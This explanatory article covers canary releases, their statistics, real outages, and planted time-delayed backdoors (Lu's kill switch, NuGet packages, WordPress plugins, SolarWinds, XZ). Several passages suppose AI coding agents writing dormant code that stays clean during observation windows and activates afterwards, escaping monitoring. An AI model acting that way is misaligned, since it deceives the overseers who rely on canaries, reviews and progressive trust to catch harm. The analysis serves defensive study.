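# Code from AI agents that passes a canary release and activates later

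## What are canary releases, and what do they assume about the author?

A canary release puts new software into service gradually. The operator runs the new version on a small part of the service for a limited time and compares that part with the rest before deciding whether to extend the release. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground to warn them of gas, which overcame the birds first. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all release changes in similar ways, and the method works well for catching ordinary programming mistakes.

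A harder case is when the author of a change intends harm and arranges for it to come later. Dormant code is code in a running system whose harmful effect has not yet occurred. Its activation condition is whatever must be true before it takes effect, such as a date, a setting or a kind of input. Employees can write such code, and the AI systems that now write and submit software changes with little supervision could in principle do so too. Whether a canary release would catch it depends on how releases work.

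### From pull request to full exposure

Suppose a programmer wants to change the part of an online shop that looks up prices. The programmer edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the team's shared code. The next steps differ from firm to firm. In 2020, Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business), wrote an unusually detailed account of the company's practice. AWS (2021) attached it to comments on software security for the US standards agency NIST.

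At Amazon, a team member must approve every change, and the release system blocks unapproved code. The reviewer judges whether the code is correct and has enough tests, whether monitoring will cover it, and whether the team can safely undo it. Some teams ask the programmer to list the tests already run. The programmer then merges the change into the shared code and, by Liguori's account, usually forgets about it, and no developer looks at the code again before it reaches customers.

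An automated pipeline then compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces in isolation, typically against simulated versions of the services they depend on. Next, it installs the result in a series of test environments, where integration tests call the real interfaces as a customer would, with valid and invalid requests. The last of these environments resembles production (the live service) as closely as the team can manage.

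Real shoppers now use the new price lookup for the first time. In the canary release, the pipeline installs it on one machine, or the nearest equivalent, which handles at most about ten percent of the requests in its region, and waits for at least an hour. If nothing goes wrong, a staged rollout widens the release step by step, for example by region or by share of users. Amazon starts with a quiet region, where a failure would affect few customers, and then moves to a busy one, where customers will probably exercise every new path through the code. After that, it releases to regions in groups.

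Between steps, the pipeline monitors the release for a period called the observation window, or "bake time" at Amazon. A typical Amazon pipeline waits at least 12 hours after the first region and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions, so a change reaches all regions in four or five working days. Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a rule of thumb with a similar timescale, in which a release starts with 0.1% of traffic and grows tenfold every 24 hours, reaching everyone on the fourth day.

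If too many requests fail or responses slow down during the release, an alarm goes off and the pipeline rolls the service back to the earlier version. This rollback often starts before the on-call engineer has begun to investigate.

A feature flag is a setting that turns installed code on or off without a new release. The shop could keep the new price lookup switched off through the entire rollout and switch it on a month later. AWS recommends flags to reduce risk, since a team can switch off a troublesome feature without a rollback. Amazon sends flag changes through a separate pipeline with the same safeguards, because a bad setting can break a service just as bad code can. This second rollout, of the flag change, is essential because almost none of the new feature ran during the first one, which therefore gave almost no information about it.

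### How the comparison works

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, is the standard description of the method. During a canary release, one part of the service runs the new version while the rest keeps the old version and serves as the control group. The procedure is a comparison between the two.

The chapter's example is a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it were released everywhere at once, one request in five would fail until someone fixed it. A canary that sends it 5% of the traffic raises the error rate of the whole service by 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. More generally, a version that fails a fraction *f* of its requests and receives a fraction *c* of the traffic adds *f* × *c* to the overall error rate while the canary lasts.

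Google's engineers count these failures against an error budget, the amount of failure that a service can have while still meeting its reliability target. For example, a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of complete failure. Running the faulty version on all traffic for an hour would use the equivalent of 12 of those minutes, while running it on 5% of traffic for an hour would use 36 seconds.

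Sending the canary only a small share of traffic protects users but makes a fault harder to see. An increase of one percentage point in errors may look like ordinary noise on a graph of the whole service, so the operator has to measure the canary and control groups separately. The canary's 20% error rate then stands out beside a control group with hardly any errors. The two groups also have to run at the same time. If a team replaces the old version completely on a Monday and compares the days before and after, it is comparing a weekend with a working day. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guidance for an open-source release tool, also recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version next to the canary, with the same size and traffic, because a program that has been running for weeks differs from a newly started one in its memory use and stored data.

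At large firms, software makes the comparison too. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that Google uses to evaluate hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. Each check compares one measurement in the two groups, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and one failed check normally fails the release. The system tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either version is healthy in any absolute sense. A new version that behaves just like the old one during the test therefore passes, whatever else it contains.

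### Choosing the size, the window and the metrics

A canary has to be large enough, and last long enough, to represent the full release. A service whose users do many different things needs a larger sample than one whose requests are much alike, and a busy service collects its sample faster. Davidovič and Beyer put the practical minimum for Google's system at five minutes of data. Spinnaker's guidance suggests starting with three hours and at least 50 data points for each metric. Amazon's pipelines can also wait for a set number of requests to a particular operation, such as a hundred, so that a canary does not pass just because there was little traffic. For slow work such as video encoding, the canary must last for at least one complete job.

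Time of day matters because performance faults tend to appear only under heavy load, which a canary run overnight may never receive. Amazon's teams avoid releasing at night and on weekends because engineers take longer to respond then.

All of this favours long windows, but frequent releases limit how long a canary can run. A canary of several days fits a weekly release schedule but not a daily one. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's measurements and make the state of the system hard to follow. A team that follows this advice and releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each canary.

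Such schedules are no longer unusual. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) measured the release histories of five programs that run AI coding agents. OpenCode released most often, with 18 releases a week and a median gap of under three hours, compared with 0.8 releases a week for the code editor VS Code. At OpenCode's pace, the three-hour canary that Spinnaker suggests would often not fit between one release and the next. However, people install these programs on their own machines, so the figures do not show that anyone's canary window has shrunk. InfoQ (2026) reports that AI assistants have made code so much easier to write that review, testing and deployment increasingly hold up delivery, which gives firms a reason to hurry those steps.

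Choosing which metrics to watch involves a similar compromise. Google advises ranking the candidates by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a simple web service, the best metrics are the share of requests that fail and the response time. Processor load is a poor metric for such a service because it can rise without harming users.

The list is short because more metrics cause more false alarms. Suppose each metric wrongly fails one good release in a hundred, independently of the others, and any single failure stops the release. Twelve metrics would then stop about 11% of good releases, and a hundred metrics about 63%. Engineers who see that many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Even with Google's more careful system, Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users disregarded a failed canary and pushed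 a broken release.

### Mistaken authors and strategic authors

A canary release catches a fault only if the fault appears in a representative sample of traffic, does so within the observation window, and changes a metric that someone is watching.

This assumption is reasonable for mistakes. According to Google, most bugs scale linearly with user traffic, because each failure comes from a request reaching broken code. One percent of the traffic then produces about one percent of the failures, which is enough to notice on a busy service. Less common bugs build up over several requests, as when one request damages data that a later one reads.

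Microsoft's experience was similar. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of that name, which monitors releases across the company's Azure cloud. Most catastrophic problems there appeared within an hour of a rollout. Of the rollouts that Gandalf stopped as suspicious, 99.2% had not yet reached general production. That percentage excludes faults that Gandalf missed, but over eight months the team also found no high-impact outage that a bad release had caused in the components that host customers' virtual machines.

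Some faults did take longer to appear, in one case more than 32 hours. Li and colleagues explain that such faults are usually triggered only by a particular kind of use, such as access to a certain directory. Gandalf therefore runs a slower 30-day analysis alongside its one-hour monitoring. Even so, its scoring gives the most weight to failures soon after a release and gradually discounts older releases as possible causes. In another case, an update deleted an important folder with no immediate effect. When a customer's later update touched that folder, the system attributed the failure to the later update. The weighting is sensible for a company with hundreds of rollouts a day, but it assumes that the engineers are trying to do their jobs.

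*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, gives comparable evidence from CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. The company's canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. The early version missed some faults even though nobody had tried to deceive it. When a programmer accidentally deleted part of a service, the canary had no matching measurements to compare. When a change altered the format of shared data, the canary group sometimes showed fewer errors than the control, because only the new version could read the new format. The company now also tracks orders from start to finish.

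A canary release can catch mistakes because an author who makes one doesn't know where the fault is, and so can't time it to appear after the observation window. A strategic author is a person or AI that writes code to escape detection, taking into account how others will check it. Such an author knows where the harm lies and may know that operators watch new releases closely for a while and less closely afterwards. An author who knows this can write code that causes no problems during the observation window, so the absence of problems in that window is much weaker evidence that the code is safe.

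Canary metrics can also miss harm that starts immediately. Google notes in a footnote that its error-budget calculation covers availability, not incidents such as data leaks. A service can answer every request promptly and correctly while leaking customers' records.

In *Design for Recovery*, Google security engineers Joyner, McCune and colleagues draw a similar distinction between authors. They define accidental errors as those made by people with good intent, and treat software bugs as a delayed form of them. Malicious actors may be knowledgeable insiders, and may deliberately imitate the other kinds of error. Such imitation limits what a rollback achieves. A rollback restores the service either way, and after a real mistake the programmer then fixes the bug. After a disguised attack, however, the author is still on the team and everyone believes the problem was a bug.

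### Security rests on other layers too

Engineers built canary releases to improve reliability, not to stop malicious insiders, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that canarying does not solve every problem and should not replace testing or monitoring. Firms that worry about insiders use other barriers. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, describes what those barriers should be. Like *Design for Recovery*, it is a chapter of the handbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020). It says that a second person must review every change, including changes to settings, and that locked-down machines must build the software. The live service should also reject any program that lacks a provenance record, which is a tamper-resistant record of who or what wrote, reviewed and built it.

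The chapter also matches threats with defences, but it doesn't list canary releases as a defence against either accidental vulnerabilities or deliberate backdoors (hidden ways into the system). It recommends code review and automated testing for vulnerabilities that an engineer introduces by accident, which greatly reduce the chance of mistakes. For backdoors submitted by an adversary, it recommends only code review, which makes the attack harder and more likely to be detected but offers no protection if insiders collude.

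So the reply is right, but it relies mostly on the reviewer. A provenance record can show that the program in service is the one the reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer understood it. The division of labour is also less clear in practice than in the handbook. AWS concedes that Liguori's article is not specifically about security, yet it offered the article to NIST as an indication of how security improves when a firm constantly updates and monitors its own service.

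The author at the start of this process can be a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and submits code over many steps with little supervision. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes the basic design as a language model in a loop that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and checks the results until it reaches its goal or a stopping point. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples, and GitHub Copilot brings such abilities into the pull request. Agents make mistakes as people do, and a canary catches those mistakes in the same way. Dauginis and Chen recommend canaries for this purpose, as a lightweight safeguard for when AI writes more of the code.

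Firms also use gradual exposure to build trust in the agents themselves. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes developers at a software company who began by approving each of the agent's edits and commands, and moved to an autonomous mode as their confidence grew. The paper compares this to moving a change through staging into production, and suggests that progressive exposure may be a general principle for adopting agents. The comparison is apt, and the approach makes the same assumption about the agent that a canary release makes about code, that good behaviour under close watch predicts good behaviour afterwards.

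Agents that modify themselves need a further rule. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts an agent's own updates through a canary stage and forbids an update from altering itself during that stage, because the operator would otherwise be monitoring a different update from the one that passed the earlier audit. Dormant code can follow this rule and still cause harm after the canary, because it can activate without being changed.

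## What does a clean canary result prove?

A canary release with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the new version fails. The limit comes from a short calculation that doctors also use. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. They pointed out that a complication absent from a series can still happen to a later patient, and gave a formula for the highest risk consistent with such a series.

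### The rule of three

Suppose each request to a new version fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. One request succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* requests in a row all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. After a clean run, the operator can therefore reject every value of *p* that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

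(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues recommend for series of more than 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If a service receives 10,000 requests a minute and sends 5% of them to a canary for an hour, the canary handles 10,000 × 0.05 × 60 = 30,000 requests. If all of them succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/30,000, or 0.01%. At that rate, the whole service would have 1,440 failures in its 14.4 million daily requests, or one a minute.

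Higher traffic doesn't reduce the number of daily failures that a clean canary can't rule out. Ten times the traffic makes the bound on the failure rate ten times lower, but that bound then applies to ten times as many requests. If a canary receives a share *c* of the traffic for *T* days without a failure, the service could still have up to 3/(*cT*) failures a day after full release. To lower that limit from 1,440 a day to one, the 5% canary would have to run without a failure for 60 days.

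Few services run for an hour without any failures, and these background errors make a clean canary result weaker evidence that the new version is safe. If the old version already fails 0.1% of requests, a canary of 30,000 requests should have about 30 failures, and that count can easily vary by 11 in either direction by chance. A new fault that affects 0.03% of requests would add only nine failures, which could be mistaken for chance variation.

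*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% means a version worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this version has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on what the operator had reason to believe before the test.

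Engineers use the same arithmetic for systems whose failure could kill people. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the United Kingdom had a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and its hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. Demonstrating those targets at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 and 46,000 demands without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright that favours a cautious approach if a failure does occur. The assessor keeps the failure on the record, assumes that the fix changed nothing, and works out from there how many more clean demands to require. This is stricter than restarting the count from zero after a fix, as a team does when it repairs a rejected release and runs a new canary.

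### Independence and a constant failure rate

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and the failure rate stays the same after the observation window closes.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that a test case must be as likely to come up in the test as in real operation. A canary meets this requirement better than most tests because it receives real requests from real users, whereas laboratory tests have to imitate real usage. However, the match holds only for the hours when the canary runs.

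Independence is more doubtful, because failures tend to come in clusters. Salako and Zhao describe this with two numbers, the overall failure rate *x* and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The chance that *n* tests all succeed is then

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals *x*, a failure doesn't change the next request's chance of failing, and the formula reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ, the expression behind the rule of three. If λ is 99%, failures arrive in bursts averaging 100. The canary's 30,000 requests then carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 1%, which would allow 144,000 failures a day on the example service.

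In the extreme case where λ is 1, the requests either all succeed or all fail. The chance of a clean run is then 1 − *x* regardless of the number of requests, which Salako and Zhao call a bleak result. Software with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 would pass with a probability of almost 0.9999, whether it handled ten requests or ten billion.

Salako and Zhao also asked how much a slight doubt about independence should matter. They gave three imaginary assessors different opinions of the software, and gave each a 5% suspicion that failures cluster and a 5% suspicion that they alternate with successes. Then they calculated the lowest confidence in the software that was consistent with those beliefs. As clean tests accumulated, this confidence rose, levelled off, and finally fell towards zero. It fell because software with any steady failure rate eventually fails, so a very long clean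 run begins to suggest that the tests cannot reveal the failures. The result depends on the assessors' certainty that the software has some fault. When Salako and Zhao allowed a chance that it had none, preliminary results came much closer to the ordinary calculation. An operator who thinks most changes are harmless therefore has no reason to lose confidence after every week without a failure.

The premise that matters most for dormant code is a constant failure rate. Salako and Zhao's model assumes a fixed overall rate, which they list as a limitation because real failures can depend on the time or place. For example, aircraft software may face its hardest conditions in the season when the weather along a route is bad. Where the rate changes over time, they suggest estimating the chance of future operation without failure instead of a single failure rate. A canary alone cannot provide that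 estimate because it has no data from the future conditions. Dormant code is an extreme case because its rate of harm is zero until the activation condition holds and may then jump to 100%.

### When the activation condition never occurs

Suppose an engineer thinks there is one chance in 100 that a change contains an ordinary bug that would make 0.01% of requests fail. Such a bug would go undetected through 30,000 requests only 5% of the time, so after a clean canary of that size the engineer can lower the estimate to about one in 2,000. After 60,000 clean requests, the estimate falls to about one in 40,000.

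Now suppose the one chance in 100 is that the change contains dormant code whose activation condition will not occur during the canary. The canary will be clean whether or not the code is there, so the engineer's estimate should remain one in 100. Sending more traffic to the canary, even half of the service's traffic, would not change this.

A canary that runs for a week covers 7 of the 365 dates in a year. If a fault depends on one date, and that date is equally likely to be any in the year, the canary has a 1.9% chance of running on that date. The table shows how the two kinds of evidence grow for the example service with its 5% canary.

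| Length of clean canary | Clean requests | Failures a day still possible, for an ordinary bug | Calendar dates covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30,000 | 1,440 | 1 (0.3%) |
| 1 day | 720,000 | 60 | 1 (0.3%) |
| 1 week | 5.04 million | about 9 | 7 (1.9%) |
| 60 days | 43.2 million | 1 | 60 (16%) |

The second row has 24 times as many clean requests as the first, but both rows cover only one date. It is reasonable to treat the date as random if the fault is a mistake, but not if the code's author is acting strategically.

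Even if the condition does occur, somebody still has to notice the harm. The chance of detection is therefore a product:

chance of detection = chance that the condition occurs during the window × chance that a watched metric then reacts.

Better monitoring raises only the chance that a metric reacts. Microsoft's Gandalf is about as good at detecting faults as any published system. For updates to the software that manages the Azure cloud, Li and colleagues report that it flagged 99.8% of bad rollouts and that 94.9% of its alarms were correct. Even if a metric reacted 99.8% of the time, a one-week canary would detect the date fault with a probability of only 0.019 × 0.998, or 1.9%.

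Medical researchers make nearly the same distinction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A canary report usually gives the numbers and duration but is less likely to mention what nobody was measuring.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

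An accident at Google followed the same pattern. Google published an incident report within days, and Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced it in full in its status notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks that each request to Google's cloud interfaces is permitted and within the customer's quota. Every region runs its own copy of the program, which reads the rules from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies any rule change to all regions almost instantly.

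On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing a version of Service Control with an additional quota check. The release went out region by region, as it should. The faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change arrived during the rollout. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares the new code to a land mine. Each region looked healthy because the faulty code had not run there, so Google continued the rollout to the next region.

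At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, two weeks after the release date, somebody entered a policy change that mistakenly contained blank fields. The change reached every region within seconds. The new code tried to read a value that did not exist, had no error handling, and crashed. Each copy of Service Control restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers started work on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code came with a "red button", a switch that could disable that part of the program. The switch was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the crashes began and was fully rolled out within 40 minutes. Smaller regions then started to recover. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, because Google had not programmed them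 to wait for random, lengthening intervals before retrying. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google's status page was also down, and the first public notice took about an hour to appear. Some customers got no alerts from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* (2025) lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected and reports that the knock-on effects lasted until after 6 pm, about seven hours after the outage began. GitLab, which hosts software projects, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

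During the two weeks before the crash, Service Control must have handled an enormous number of requests without running the faulty code. By the rule of three, those requests would have justified a very low upper bound on the failure rate, and the bound would have been correct until a policy that triggered the faulty code arrived. A slower rollout would have limited the damage, because if only one region had been running the new version on 12 June, only that region would have crashed.

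Google said the problem was that the change lacked a feature flag. Its engineers use flags to enable a feature region by region and project by project, starting with internal projects. They wrote that with a flag "the issue would have been caught in staging". Hochstein asks how they can know this, given that the fault stayed hidden in production for two weeks. Perhaps a flag would have led someone to test that part of the code by hand, but he says he knows too little about Google's process to tell.

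Hochstein has good reason to doubt that a feature flag would have prevented the crash, which needed both the new code and a policy with blank fields. A flag controls only the code. If Google had switched the feature on in stages during early June, while every policy was well formed, each stage could have looked as clean as the rollout did, and the crash on 12 June would still have followed. A flag would have helped if the bad policy had arrived while the feature was limited to a few internal projects, or if turning the feature on had prompted somebody to try it with unusual data. Hochstein also asks whether the policy change of 12 June was the first since the release. If earlier changes had gone through safely, the blank fields triggered the crash, and even a test with an ordinary policy change would have missed the fault.

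The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, defends flags on different grounds. It argues that they could have shortened the outage by two thirds by speeding recovery, whether or not anyone found the fault beforehand. Congdon (2025) suspects that the team either relied on the red button or mistook the regional rollout for a test of the new code, not realising that the code never ran during it. Congdon considers a red button necessary, but not a substitute for running new code gradually.

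Google promised to put flags on all changes to critical programs and to spread global data in steps. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had a similar failure on 5 December 2025 while changing its systems to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. The main change went out gradually, but engineers then turned off an internal testing tool through a global settings system that reaches every server within seconds. The "killswitch" they used had worked many times before, but never on a rule of this type, and it exposed an error that had been in the code for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that the killswitch was part of a system meant to improve reliability.

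Google Cloud had another incident on 27 February 2026, when a settings change in the safety filter for its Gemini models enabled a code path that failed on certain requests. Automated monitoring detected the problem after 17 minutes, and the disruption lasted just under two hours. In this case the symptoms appeared soon after the change that triggered them, and engineers could end the disruption by reversing that change.

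### The leap-day fault of 2012

Accidental date faults are much older than these outages. One of the best documented struck Microsoft's cloud, then called Windows Azure, on 29 February 2012. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) traces it to an error in calculating a date. Whenever a new virtual machine started, a program inside it created a security certificate valid for one year and set the expiry date by adding one to the current year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the program could not create the certificate and shut down.

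On all other days, the sum gave a valid date. One day in 1,461 is a leap day, so a one-week canary started at a random time has about a 1 in 200 chance of including one.

The fault took effect at midnight UTC, which was 4 pm on 28 February at Microsoft's headquarters. Each server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the program inside a new virtual machine, then restarted the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures, the server marked its hardware as broken. The management system then moved that server's virtual machines to healthy servers, where the same thing happened. The alarms came at 5:15 pm, 75 minutes after the start, and engineers identified the bug at 6:38 pm. At 6:55 pm Microsoft stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, which it had never done before. Most clusters (groups of about 1,000 servers) had full service again by 5:23 the next morning.

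Many clusters happened to be in the middle of a software update when the date changed. The update restarted the affected program, so the fault appeared in those clusters first, and an engineer comparing them with the rest could easily have blamed the new version. But the old version contained the same bug, so a rollback would not have removed it. When both versions contain a fault and its trigger occurs for both at once, a canary comparison can mislead or show no difference. Google recommends also checking the service against absolute targets, partly because the canary and control groups can go wrong at the same time.

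The repair caused a second outage. Seven clusters had only just begun the update, so Microsoft decided to return them to older software with the date bug fixed. Engineers tried this package on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy. At 2:47 am they installed it on all seven clusters at once instead of gradually, as usual. The package included a networking component that did not work with the older software, and every virtual machine in those clusters lost its connection, including those the leap-day bug had not affected. Engineers had missed the same defect on the test server because they had not checked whether its virtual machines could reach the network, a check they made before the next attempt.

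## How have people planted code that acts later, and how was it found?

The outages at Google and Microsoft were accidents, but in the cases below, the people who wrote the code intended harm or deception and made sure nothing would look wrong at first. No canary release caught the code in any of these cases, and other people found it, sometimes years later and sometimes by luck.

### An employee's kill switch

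Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. The company was the power-management firm Eaton, according to a local news report cited in The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, Lu began to sabotage them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* describes code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profile files, and a "kill switch" that would lock out all users if the company disabled Lu's account. He named the switch with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", where Active Directory is the company's list of user accounts.

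The department dates the malicious code to 4 August 2019 at the latest, so the kill switch had apparently been in place for at least five weeks when it activated on 9 September. It affected thousands of users around the world, and Lu's sabotage as a whole cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lu admitted to investigators on 7 October that he had written the code, but the security firm Bitdefender notes that he pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

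Lu's colleagues found the code because of the crashes. The company was investigating a disruption on 4 August when it discovered unauthorised code on a server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, which announced the indictment in 2021. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*, which draws on a court filing, adds that the code was running under Lu's user ID on a server that only he could use. The same server held the kill switch, so the code that did damage straight away led his colleagues to the code that was still dormant. If he had written only the kill switch, the lockout might have been the first sign.

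The U.S. Department of Justice's two sentencing announcements differ on what happened on 9 September. According to one, the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. According to the other, *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, it dismissed him and disabled his account. Both give October as the end of his employment, which fits the first version better. Either way, the company's action activated the code. In the indictment, the investigation comes before the request for the laptop, which suggests the company already suspected him. If so, the company locked everyone else out by taking the normal precaution of cutting off a suspect's access.

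The code was unauthorised and ran on a server that only Lu controlled, so it probably never went through a release process. Even if it had, a canary would not have exposed the kill switch, because Lu's account would have been active throughout the observation window.

### Packages set for 2027 and 2028

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries. NuGet is the registry for Microsoft's .NET programming platform. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, reported that someone using the name shanhai666 had published twelve packages on NuGet in 2023 and 2024. Three were harmless. The other nine, downloaded 9,488 times in total, worked as advertised but also contained a few lines of malicious code. Pandya works for Socket, a security firm that sells tools for screening packages.

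In eight of the nine packages, the code was set to activate after a fixed date, either 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028. After that date, each database query would have a one in five chance of shutting down the whole program. A program would then last five queries on average, so an online shop that makes 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds. A canary release would therefore crash almost at once if it ran after the date, but the code would not crash it before then.

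Socket reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025, 21 months before the first trigger date. The long delay gave outsiders time to examine the code before it did any damage. The registry has since removed the packages, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, but programs that already include them could still start crashing in August 2027. Nobody knows how many such programs exist, because download counts include repeat downloads and copies that nobody used.

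The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, is for programs that communicate with Siemens industrial controllers. It crashes those programs at random from installation until June 2028. Within the first hour or two of running, it also starts to drop most of the commands meant for the machines while appearing to send them, and Pandya warns that safety systems may then fail to engage. Although the harm starts immediately and the package had been available since 2024 at the latest, it was still on the registry when Socket published its report. Perhaps hardly anybody used it, or perhaps its users blamed their network or hardware, as Pandya expects they would.

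Pandya also argues that the delay makes an attack nearly impossible to trace, because the developers who installed a package in 2024 will have moved to other jobs by the time it activates. That is too pessimistic for a firm that keeps a full history of its code. The history would show who added the package and when, although the firm would first have to suspect the package, which is harder.

### A buyer of trusted plugins

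In *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (Anchor Hosting, 2026), Austin Ginder reconstructs a case from April 2026 in which good records helped. He manages customers' websites that run on WordPress, a program for building sites. Plugins add features to these sites, and many update automatically.

In early 2025, a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for a business with more than 30 established plugins. The first change from the new owner's account, on 8 August 2025, added a backdoor, and the accompanying note described the update as a compatibility check. The code did nothing visible for eight months, until the owner's server began sending malicious files to sites using the plugins on 5 and 6 April 2026. The files added spam that only Google's search crawler could see, so the sites looked normal to their owners. Patchstack's *critical supply chain compromise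 on 20 plugins by essentialplugin* puts the number of infected sites in the thousands.

WordPress.org, which distributes the plugins, closed 31 of them on 7 April and forced an update on the affected sites the next day. That update disabled the backdoor but left the spam on sites that already had it. Ginder heard of the problem when a client passed on a warning from WordPress.org. Ginder compared the same file in eight dated backups and found that it had almost tripled in size between the mornings of 6 and 7 April. Ginder then worked back through 939 saved snapshots of the site and found the update from the previous August.

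The plugins had earned a good reputation over years under their old owners, but that was no evidence of how the buyer would behave. *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that WordPress.org reviews new plugins but does not review an existing one when it changes hands, or tell its users. Ginder recalls a similar case from 2017, when someone bought a plugin with 200,000 installations for $15,000, filled it with payday loan advertisements, and went on to compromise at least nine plugins in the same way.

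### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. According to Tenable's *Solorigate*, versions of Orion built between March and June 2020 contained a backdoor. It was planted by intruders whom the US and British governments later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds signed an affected file with a valid certificate on 24 March, so customers' computers trusted it. The signature showed that the file came from SolarWinds, but not that SolarWinds had written everything in it. A provenance record has the same weakness if an intruder controls the machines that build the software.

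The code stayed dormant for up to two weeks after a customer installed the update, then tried to contact the intruders, according to FireEye, the security firm that discovered the operation. A customer who tried the update on a few machines for several days could easily have seen nothing unusual. About 18,000 customers were affected, but MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) cites a US government assessment that the intruders later broke into far fewer of them. Most affected customers therefore had no further damage to notice.

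The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems in June 2020, still undetected, according to a company statement quoted by TechTarget. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, almost nine months after it signed the file. It later identified two earlier customer support incidents that it believes may have been connected. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security firms without recognising the backdoor. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes Volexity, another security firm, which had investigated a break-in but could not work out how the intruders had entered. The victim had restarted the machines several times before Volexity arrived, which erased much of the evidence in their memory.

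In 2024, similarly minor oddities did lead Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, to the cause. Over several weeks, he had noticed that remote logins on a development version of the Linux system Debian were using a lot of processor time. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced both symptoms to XZ Utils, data-compression software included in many Linux systems. He first suspected Debian's copy, but the official releases contained the backdoor too. It ran only on certain kinds of system, and Freund thought it would probably allow some form of unauthorised access.

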